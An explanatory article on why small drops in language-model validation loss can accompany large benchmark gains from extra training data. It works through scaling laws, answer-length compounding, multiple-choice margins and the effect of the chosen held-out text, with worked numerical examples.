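# Why validation loss can understate the downstream value of extra training data, and how the gap changes with scale

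## What would it mean for validation loss to understate the value of data?

Validation loss, also called held-out loss, measures how well a language model predicts text it did not see in training. Developers track it during pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict each next piece of a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, described pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He also proposed that rival companies compare their models by validation loss.

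Developers also use validation loss to decide whether new text is worth the money it takes to find, license, clean or generate. They can train one model with the text and one without it, then compare the two losses. The difference is often only a few hundredths. But people use language models to answer questions and write programs, and a drop in loss that small can come with a noticeable rise in the share of correct answers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). This mismatch is why people suspect that loss understates the value of data.

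A small drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Less than a quarter of a unit separates the first of these models from the last. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluator METR, all tested on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These models differ in size, design and much else besides data, so the figures can't show how much a given batch of text improves a model.

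### From token probabilities to loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a held-out text, an evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over all positions. Sebastian Raschka writes this as

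loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it),

where n is the number of tokens scored. Suppose a model has read "The cat" and the text goes on "sat on the mat".

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| mat | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, and dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of 1.151. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16, which means that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term in OpenAI's post, is another name for the loss.

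Both figures depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If another tokenizer joined "on the" into a single token, and the model gave the whole phrase the same probability as before, the total would still be 4.605. Dividing it by three tokens instead of four gives a loss of 1.535 and a perplexity of 4.64, though the prediction is no worse. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide for programmers, warns of this effect, and Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a measure that corrects for it. The more common remedy is bits per byte. With base-2 logarithms, the total in the example is 6.64 bits, and the four words with their leading spaces take up 15 bytes, so the result is 0.44 bits per byte under either tokenizer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passed on a concern that OpenAI's published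 series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The problem disappears when a developer trains two models with the same tokenizer and tests them on the same text, which is the usual way to judge a batch of data.

### How benchmark scoring works

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, but what counts as right depends on the benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses twelve benchmarks that cover the common definitions. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator usually computes the log-probability that the model gives each option, sometimes adjusted for length, instead of asking the model to write an answer. The question counts as correct if the right option ranks first. For trivia and school mathematics, the model writes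 an answer, and the evaluator checks whether it matches the key exactly. For programming, the model writes code, and the evaluator runs it against tests. The usual score for programming is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes the tests; pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does.

Unlike loss, all of these scores have a threshold. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 2 to 20 percent greatly lowers its loss on that text, but it gets no credit for the question if a wrong option still has a probability of 30 percent.

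Multiple-choice scores also start well above zero, since guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Krajewski and colleagues therefore rescaled accuracy Q to (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q_random is the score from guessing. An accuracy of 40 percent on a four-option test becomes 20 percent. They estimated Q_random from ten very small models, because it can differ from one divided by the number of options.

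Accuracy also depends on post-training, which pretraining loss does not capture. This stage includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows it. He still called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A test of the value of extra data therefore has to hold post-training fixed, or it will attribute gains from post-training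 to the data.

### The additive scaling law

To say what extra data ought to do to loss, researchers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models and then a larger one called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is held-out loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants to fit.

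E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could sensibly follow "She opened the". *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, which would remain even with infinite model size and infinite data. The excess loss above E has two parts. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^b is the loss added because the model has seen a limited number of examples of them. With the model size fixed, each doubling of the data multiplies B/D^b by 2^−b and doesn't change A/N^a, as *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) explains for a law of the same form.

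The constants took some correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the original optimizer had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants had made the fit worse still. Their version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

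Doubling the training text of a 10-billion-parameter model from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the data term from 0.197 to 0.153, a drop of 0.044. The whole loss falls from about 2.175 to 2.131, or 2 percent, which makes the extra data look hardly worthwhile. The same drop is 12 percent of the excess loss, the part that training can reduce. Hoffmann's original constants would give a drop of 0.054 instead of 0.044, so even the estimated change in loss depends on a careful fit.

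The same saving of 0.044 holds for a model of 1 billion parameters or of 100 billion. N does not appear in the data term, so in this formula the loss saved by extra data does not depend on model size at all. That is a property of the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues chose, and recent measurements suggest it is wrong in some settings. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated from a grid of several hundred runs how the benefit of data changes with model size. An additive law requires the answer to be zero everywhere. They found an interaction across the whole grid, mostly in the direction that data saves more loss in larger models. Their replacement raises the two terms together to a power k:

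L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k = 1, this is the additive law. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the paper's two main grids. With the constants fitted to the larger grid, doubling the data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by roughly 0.038 at 1 billion parameters and 0.048 at 10 billion, about a quarter more.

When Videau and colleagues predicted their largest runs from smaller ones on their second grid, the additive law missed by 5.2 percent of the loss on average and the coupled law by 0.7 percent. Doubling the data may lower the loss by only 2 percent, so an error of 5 percent can be larger than the effect a developer is trying to estimate. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also reports that the effects of size and data do not appear fully separable. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the first joint law, which preceded Chinchilla's,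 as one in which the two effects could not be fitted separately. But on the original Chinchilla measurements and a set of runs on code, Videau and colleagues got a k of 0.77 to 0.90, which is much closer to additive, and their law did no better than the additive one. The additive law is a fair first approximation, but its least reliable part is the assumption that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

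### Two currencies for the same data

We can measure the value of extra data in two ways, both of which compare a model trained with the data to one trained without it. The first is the reduction in held-out loss. The second is the rise in benchmark accuracy when both models get the same post-training and scoring. The change in loss is measured in hundredths of a unit and the change in accuracy in percentage points, with no obvious way to convert between them. We need a common unit to judge whether one measure understates the data's value relative to the other.

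Tokens can serve as that unit. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes how to convert loss into tokens. A researcher chooses an ordinary training method as the reference, trains with it on several amounts of data, and fits a curve from tokens to loss. The curve then gives the number of tokens the reference would need to match another method's loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) calls this number "effective data". The data-efficiency multiplier is the ratio of two effective-data amounts. In the Chinchilla example, a new method that lowers the loss by 0.044 while using the same 100 billion tokens has a multiplier of 2, because ordinary training would have needed 200 billion.

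The accuracy multiplier is calculated the same way, using a reference curve of benchmark score against training tokens. If ordinary training needed 300 billion tokens to match the new method's accuracy, the accuracy multiplier would be 3, and validation loss would have understated the method's value by a third.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) measured data efficiency by both loss and accuracy. They trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens of web text for many epochs (full passes over the same data), and combined the predictions of several models. By loss, their baseline was worth about 10 times its data, their new method 12 times, and a longer run of that method 12.9 times. By average accuracy on three benchmarks, the multipliers were higher, at 12.2, 14.2 and 16.0. The accuracy multipliers are fragile, though, because when a reference curve is nearly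 flat, a small change in score changes the multiplier a lot. The increase from 14.2 to 16.0 came from a rise in average accuracy from 65.73 to 66.00 percent, while the standard errors on the benchmark scores are about a full point or more.

### Two claims that sound alike

"Validation loss understates the value of data" can mean two things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

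The first claim is that the same drop in loss can produce different gains in accuracy. Suppose accuracy Q depends only on loss L, so that every model, whatever its size or amount of training data, lies on a single curve Q = f(L). If the curve is not a straight line, the same 0.044 drop in loss may raise accuracy by half a point where the curve is shallow and by several points where it is steep. Anyone who looks only at the drop in loss will then undervalue data where the curve is steep. But a developer who knows the curve can calculate accuracy from loss alone, without running the benchmark.

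Supporting this claim would require showing that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, all fall on one curve of benchmark error against loss, with no more scatter than the noise in the benchmark explains. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, came close to showing this for average error across tasks. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and training well beyond that ratio is called overtraining. Within each collection, average error on 17 tasks followed one smooth curve in the loss, and a curve fitted to runs that used less compute predicted the largest model's average error to within one percentage point.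 Error on individual tasks was harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance, which favours a clean curve.

The second claim is stronger. It holds that extra data raises accuracy by more than the curve predicts from the loss. The excess is the residual gain:

residual gain = measured accuracy − f(measured loss)

Suppose a developer doubles the data and the loss falls by 0.044. On the known curve, that drop should raise accuracy from 52 to 55 percent, but the new model scores 57. Three of the five points follow from the slope of the curve, so they belong to the first claim. The other two are a residual gain. If such gains are real and regular, no table can reliably convert loss into accuracy, because two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do. The developer then has to test the models.

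The clearest evidence for the second claim would come from comparing two models with equal held-out loss, a small one trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less. If the small model repeatedly scores higher on downstream tasks, the extra data improved it in a way that the loss did not measure. If the two models score the same, the first claim is enough to explain the result. If the large model scores higher, loss overstates the value of data relative to that of parameters.

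Differences in post-training can produce a false residual, as with GPT-4o and o3. So can a change in the kind of text. Gadre and colleagues found that loss predicts average accuracy among models trained on the same data, so a developer who adds textbooks to web pages may move the model to a different curve. The benefit would be real, but it would come from the textbooks' content, and adding more web pages might not produce it. A false residual can also come from an inaccurate curve. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss from the training budget, and then accuracy from that predicted loss, compounds the errors of both steps. A residual should therefore be calculated from a model's measured loss, using a curve fitted to other models.

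Multipliers help distinguish the claims. If every model lies on one curve, with accuracy always rising as loss falls, then the amount of ordinary data that matches a method's loss also matches its accuracy, so the two multipliers are equal whatever the curve's shape. Curvature therefore cannot explain a lasting difference between them. If the difference between Mandal and colleagues' multipliers of 12.9 and 16.0 survived larger tests, it would mean that their method has a residual gain. But their method repeats text and combines models, so even a firm result would not show whether new text does the same.

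### What "scale" means in the claim

Another version of the claim is that loss and accuracy diverge as models grow. "Grow" can mean adding parameters while keeping the amount of data fixed, or increasing both together, as when a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The calculations give different results in these two cases, even before benchmark accuracy is considered.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, doubling the data from 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.044 at every model size. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters starts from 20 billion tokens, and doubling them lowers the loss by 0.080. The reduction is 0.034 at 10 billion parameters and 0.015 at 100 billion. It shrinks because the larger models start from more tokens, not because they have more parameters. If each doubling added the same number of accuracy points at all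 three sizes, accuracy gained per unit of loss would rise more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the benefit from data had not grown. Anyone claiming that the gap widens with scale therefore has to specify which of N and D is changing, and whether the gap is measured in accuracy points per unit of loss or in residual gain.

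## Why can a small drop in loss bring a large rise in accuracy?

Accuracy rises steeply in places as loss falls because benchmarks do not average over tokens the way loss does. An exact-match test requires every token in the answer to be correct, and a multiple-choice test compares a few options with one another. On either kind of test, lowering loss by a few hundredths can raise accuracy by several points.

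### Long answers compound small errors

Suppose a test accepts exactly one answer, such as the digits of a sum. A model that writes the answer token by token gets credit only if every token is right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding emergent abilities of language models from the loss perspective*, start from an identity: the probability that a model gives to the right answer is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. If the answer has T tokens and the average loss on them is L, the total is LT, so

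accuracy ≈ exp(−LT).

The table gives the accuracy in percent for several answer lengths and losses.

| Answer length T | L = 0.10 | L = 0.08 | L = 0.05 | L = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| 20 | 13.5 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 54.9 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

For a 20-token answer, lowering the loss from 0.10 to 0.08 raises accuracy from 13.5 to 20.2 percent, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.03 raises accuracy from 36.8 to 54.9 percent. Both drops multiply accuracy by exp(0.02 × 20), or 1.49, but the second adds more percentage points because the starting accuracy is higher. The gain also depends on answer length. For one-token answers, a drop of 0.02 adds less than two points anywhere in the table. For hundred-token answers, the same drop from a loss of 0.10 adds almost nothing, because nearly every attempt still contains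 a mistake.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, tested this reasoning on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to match, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

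They concluded that the sudden jumps come from the scoring rule, not the models. A post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), accepts the mathematics but denies that all such jumps are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning, require several steps in a row to be right. For judging the value of data, the post's position is stronger, since someone who needs a working program has little use for one in which only 95 percent of the tokens are correct.

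The formula is only a rough guide. Its L is the loss on answer tokens, which may not fall in step with the held-out loss on web pages that developers usually track. It also treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions have a loss of 0.02 per token and the other half 0.18. The average is still 0.10, but accuracy on 20-token answers is 34.9 percent instead of 13.5 because the model gets most of the easy half right. Cutting every loss by a fifth then raises accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 under the formula, so mixed difficulty makes the curve flatter in this example.

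*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a popular version of the argument, in which every token has the same independent chance of error. Models can look back at their output as they write, and there is evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text. So exp(−LT) is more useful for explaining why the curve bends than for predicting any particular score.

### Multiple choice depends on the gap between options

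A multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks first, and so on the gap between the options' losses. Suppose a model's total loss is 8.0 on the right option and 7.9 on the strongest wrong one. The wrong option is about 1.1 times as probable as the right one, so the model gets the question wrong. If further training lowers both losses by 0.5, the model predicts the text much better but still gets the question wrong. If training instead lowers only the right option's loss, by 0.15, the model gets the question right. For a ten-token option, that is a drop of 0.015 per token.

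In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this comparison weakens the link between training and score. They followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option rose steadily with training compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, that share fell to 40 percent. Scoring each question as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. To predict accuracy, a developer therefore also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change, which the usual scaling laws for loss do not cover.

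Accuracy can even improve while validation loss gets worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly study models that learn to fill in masked tokens in any order. But in one experiment they trained an ordinary autoregressive model, which predicts text from left to right. It had 1 billion parameters and trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens for 64 epochs. After a while the model began to overfit. It fitted its training text more closely, but its predictions of new text got worse, so validation loss rose.

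Ni and colleagues tracked the model's loss on the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions during training. At the first check, after 3,600 training steps, the loss was already much lower on the right options than on the wrong ones. Once overfitting set in, the loss rose on both, but it rose faster on the wrong options, so the gap kept widening. Benchmark accuracy also kept improving.

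Ni and colleagues suggest that overconfidence can make loss rise while accuracy improves. Lowering the probability of the true next token from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the loss at that position. A few such errors can raise the average loss even as the model gets better at ranking the options. The same may hold for written answers, if the overconfident errors fall mostly on tokens that don't matter to the task. In a larger run, with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion unique tokens of code, they again found that validation loss began to worsen well before programming scores did.

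The first model's loss fell and then rose, so it passed through some loss values twice, with higher accuracy the second time. No single curve from loss to accuracy can describe that run, so the later improvement is a residual gain rather than an effect of slope. But the gain came from rereading the same text, which makes it weak evidence about new text. The measurement is also incomplete, because Ni and colleagues averaged the loss over the wrong options, while accuracy depends on the strongest wrong option. Accuracy also falls eventually, and in their runs on 0.5 billion tokens it had declined by epoch 192.

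### Most of the loss cannot be removed

In the Chinchilla example, doubling the data lowered the loss by 0.044, which was 2 percent of the total loss but 12 percent of the excess loss. The 12 percent figure is more relevant for many benchmark answers because they lack the unpredictability of ordinary prose. For example, only one string of digits is the correct answer to a sum.

For this reason, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the excess loss as the L in exp(−LT). Suppose that a model's loss on 20-token answers is 0.10 and shrinks in proportion to its excess loss on general text. A 12 percent reduction in excess loss then raises accuracy from 13.5 to 17.2 percent. Someone who used the 2 percent figure instead would expect only 14.1 percent. The assumed proportionality will fail if the new text has little to do with the questions.

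The difference matters most for models that are already good. When LT is small, the error rate is about equal to LT, so halving the mistakes requires halving the excess loss. In the Chinchilla example, the excess is about 0.36 of a total loss of 2.18. Halving it would lower the total by only 8 percent, though Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 90 times the training compute.

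### Fitted curves from loss to accuracy

These mechanisms give the general shape of the curve, but its constants have to come from measurements. Gadre and colleagues fitted average error on their 17 tasks with the formula

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL),

where ε is the error of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error falls. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the answer length, this is the exact-match formula again. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted all three constants to data, which allows for guessing and for a mixture of tasks. The slope of the curve is γ(ε − Err). At the starting error it is zero, and it grows in proportion to the progress that the model has made. A model that has cut its error by 20 points therefore gains twice as much from the next small drop in loss as one that has cut it by 10.

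For the largest model trained on C4, a collection of web text, the predicted average error was off by 0.14 percent of its value, but the prediction for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was off by 80 percent. Predicting the average accurately also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the relative error in the predicted average for the largest model trained on RedPajama, another collection, rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

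*ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual training, uses a similar formula for six English tasks: accuracy = a × exp(−L) + b. The plain correlations between loss and accuracy ranged from −0.909 to −0.997. With correlations that strong, a straight line would fit some of these tasks almost as well, so they are better evidence of a close link between loss and accuracy than of a particular curve.

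Other researchers use an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. Krajewski and colleagues fitted logistic curves to their benchmarks using loss on either general text or the test questions, and in both cases the curves usually explained more than 95 percent of the variation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses both shapes as baselines, an exponential in loss and an S-curve in the logarithm of training steps. It also notes that machine translation scores can get worse while the loss is still falling, so some tasks fit neither shape.

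### Predicting accuracy without loss

Krajewski and colleagues went on to leave loss out altogether. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted accuracy directly to training compute C. With 20 tokens per parameter, they found that

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the form that exp(−LT) would produce if the loss on answers fell as a power of compute, since −log Q would then equal LT. Krajewski and colleagues do not claim that mechanism, and they fitted the law to multiple-choice tests as well, where the argument about answer length does not apply.

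They fitted the constants to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across the twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. When they predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss with a logistic curve, the average relative error was about three times that of the direct law. Part of that error comes from forecasting the loss, and would be absent if the loss were measured on a finished model.

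A second version of the law separates model size N from training tokens D:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

It can estimate how much accuracy the doubling adds, even though the doubling lowers loss only slightly. The table applies the published constants to a 10-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with 100 billion tokens (%) | Accuracy with 200 billion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions, multiple choice) | 73.9 | 75.8 |
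| HumanEval (programming) | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, written answers) | 35.1 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.0 | 47.2 |

On these curves, doubling the data raises the score by about 2 points on one test and 10 on another. The 0.044 drop in loss comes from other models and other text, so dividing these gains by that drop would not give a true slope. But the comparison shows that a developer can learn little about scores from a 2 percent change in loss.

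This version of the law, which the table uses, had an average error of 1.8 points on runs held out from the fit, nearly as large as the predicted gain on ARC-Easy. The training text was also 15 percent code and 10 percent worked mathematics, so doubling the tokens doubles the material closest to HumanEval and GSM8K. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so a developer who adds only web pages should not expect a ten-point gain on GSM8K.

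Under this law, doubling the data multiplies the rescaled accuracy by a fixed factor, about 1.28 for GSM8K, so a larger model with a higher score gains more points from each doubling.

### Where the curve is flat

A small drop in loss brings a large rise in accuracy only where the curve relating accuracy to loss is steep. On a four-option test, for example, accuracy might follow a logistic curve with k = 10, rising from the guessing score of 25 percent to a ceiling of 95 percent as loss falls. Around the midpoint, a drop of 0.05 in loss adds 8.7 percentage points. If the loss starts 0.4 above the midpoint, the same drop adds 0.8 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error near chance is about 1.4 points, so a developer could easily see no gain and conclude that the data was worthless.

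Accuracy on questions that require written answers also has a floor, near zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that this floor comes partly from using too few test questions. When they generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1 percent will usually score zero, and so will one with half that accuracy.

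Researchers deal with the floor in different ways. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces accuracy on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval with the model's bits per byte on the correct answer, which keeps improving while accuracy is still close to random. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs less than 5 points above chance when they fitted the compute law. Both filters leave out the region where loss falls but accuracy does not change. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that performance becomes predictable only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

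The two families of curves differ near the top of the accuracy scale. On a logistic curve, the accuracy gained per unit drop in loss shrinks as the score nears its ceiling. On the exponential curves, it keeps growing until the loss reaches its irreducible minimum, and progress slows only because each further drop in loss is harder to get. Real benchmarks also cap accuracy below 100 percent, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Krajewski and colleagues allowed for this by adding a constant to their compute law, and estimated the highest attainable accuracy at 90.3 percent for PIQA, 91.2 for HellaSwag and 94.7 for LAMBADA. The method is unreliable when no model has come near the ceiling, as with WebQS, a set of factual questions, for which it gave an implausible 51 percent.

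A flat score near the ceiling can also hide progress that matters to users. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy adds only one point but halves the number of mistakes, and Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some purposes it is better to track the error rate in orders of magnitude. Once the remaining errors come from mistakes in the answer key, neither measure helps, and a developer needs a harder test to measure the benefit of more data.

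## Does it matter which held-out text the loss is measured on?

It matters because held-out loss is an average over the text the evaluator set aside, and new data can teach a model things that rarely or never come up in that text. Changing the held-out text can even change which of two training sets looks better.

### A rare fact barely moves the average

Suppose that one fact, such as the year a small town got its railway station, determines one token in every 100,000 of the held-out text. Training on new data raises the model's probability for the right token from 0.01 to 0.9, so the loss at that position falls from 4.605 to 0.105. The model now correctly answers a test question about the station that it used to get wrong, but the drop of 4.5 on one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by only 0.000045, which no developer would notice.

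A model would have to learn nearly a thousand such facts to lower its loss by 0.044, the reduction from doubling the data in the Chinchilla example. Most facts are far rarer than one token in 100,000. If each fact determines one token in 10 million, learning 50 of them lowers the loss by about 0.00002, but it raises the score by five points on a 1,000-question test that happens to include one question on each. At that frequency, a held-out set of 10 million tokens also has about a 37 percent chance of not containing a particular fact.

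The same drop of 0.000045 could come from raising the probability of every correct token by 0.0045 percent, which would change almost no answers.

Rare facts produce a residual gain, meaning accuracy above what the loss predicts, only when the new text is richer in the tested facts than the text in the training runs used to fit the loss-to-accuracy curve. Ordinary text also teaches rare facts while it lowers the loss on everything else, so a curve fitted to ordinary training runs already includes their effect.

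The Russian internet company Yandex looked for such text while building the model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). It retrieved web pages that helped answer questions from a factual benchmark, and confirmed with training runs that adding those pages raised the score. Only 35 percent of the pages were in the final training corpus. Yandex had collected another 24 percent but filtered them out, and had never collected the remaining 41 percent.

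Including a page in the training data did not guarantee that the model would learn from it. When Yandex added factual pages to a much larger corpus, long training runs did not bring the expected gains. Its engineers thought this was because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. More passes over the data did not solve the problem. In a short experiment, a model trained on encyclopedia pages repeated word for word scored 59.5 percent on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Adding rewritten versions of the pages and question-answer pairs raised the score by 6.9 points.

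### New kinds of text

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a developer adds a new kind of text, such as code, mathematics or synthetic text (text written by a language model). Suppose the held-out set is 98 percent web prose and 2 percent code, and the developer replaces some of the prose in the training data with the same amount of code. Loss on code falls by 0.30 and loss on prose rises by 0.01. The overall loss rises by about 0.004, so the new data looks harmful even though the model has become much better at code. If the held-out set were 10 percent code, the overall loss would fall by 0.021 and the same data would look valuable.

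Drawing a new held-out set from the new training mix does not solve the problem. If the new mix contains more code, which can be easier to predict than prose, the loss may fall because the test got easier. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed in *SuperValid* how changing the mix disrupts the usual measurement. They trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and raised the share of synthetic text halfway through. Ordinary held-out loss jumped at the switch. They fitted a separate curve from loss to benchmark score for each half of the run, and the two curves did not meet.

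*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the web collections C4 and RedPajama. When loss is measured on C4, the two groups follow the same curve on HellaSwag. With a different validation set, the curves separate, and training on C4 appears to give much better accuracy even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looks better when loss is measured on C4, and C4 looks better when it is measured on text in 100 programming languages. The models' answers are the same in both comparisons. The reversal is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers its models' loss on programming languages without making them any better at conversation.

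Some automatic methods for choosing training text give more weight to the kinds of text on which they expect the loss to fall furthest. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) tests this idea on programming and finds that the kind of text with the largest expected fall in loss can be the opposite of the kind that later helps most on HumanEval.

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the mix from benchmark scores instead. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training many small models on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of datasets, then fitting a model that predicts benchmark scores from the mixture. Synthetic and curated code strongly improved coding scores, while conversational and knowledge-heavy text improved commonsense reasoning. The chosen mixture also did better on tests that had not been used to choose it, which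 suggests that the gains did not come merely from fitting the benchmarks. But scores on several commonsense tests fell slightly, a trade-off between tasks that a single loss figure would not reveal.

### How training data sets the curve

Researchers have measured how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from educational web pages to pure code. For each model, the researchers compared the loss on its own kind of training text with the loss on other text, and with the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The results followed a shifted power law:

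L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

L₀ is the loss on the kind of text the model trained on, and E₀ is the irreducible part of that loss. L₁ is the loss on the other text, and E₁|₀ is the lowest value L₁ could reach with unlimited training on the first dataset. K and κ are constants fitted for each pair of texts.

The exponent κ determines whether equal cuts in loss on the first text bring larger or smaller cuts on the second as the loss falls. If K = 1 and κ = 0.5, cutting the excess loss on the first text from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers L₁ by 0.085, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers L₁ by 0.131. If κ = 2, the same two cuts lower L₁ by 0.07 and 0.03.

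Models trained on web pages with little code had a κ above 1 when tested on code, so as they got better at English, each further improvement helped less with code. On multiple-choice questions, κ was usually below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these questions resemble a rare part of the training text, which models learn only when they are larger or further into training. If so, a small drop in web loss late in training can help more on such questions than the same drop earlier, even before accounting for the thresholds in benchmark scoring.

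A κ below 1 also weakens the earlier assumption that the loss on answers shrinks in proportion to the excess loss on general text. With κ at 0.5, cutting that excess loss by 12 percent cuts the removable loss on answers by only about 6 percent.

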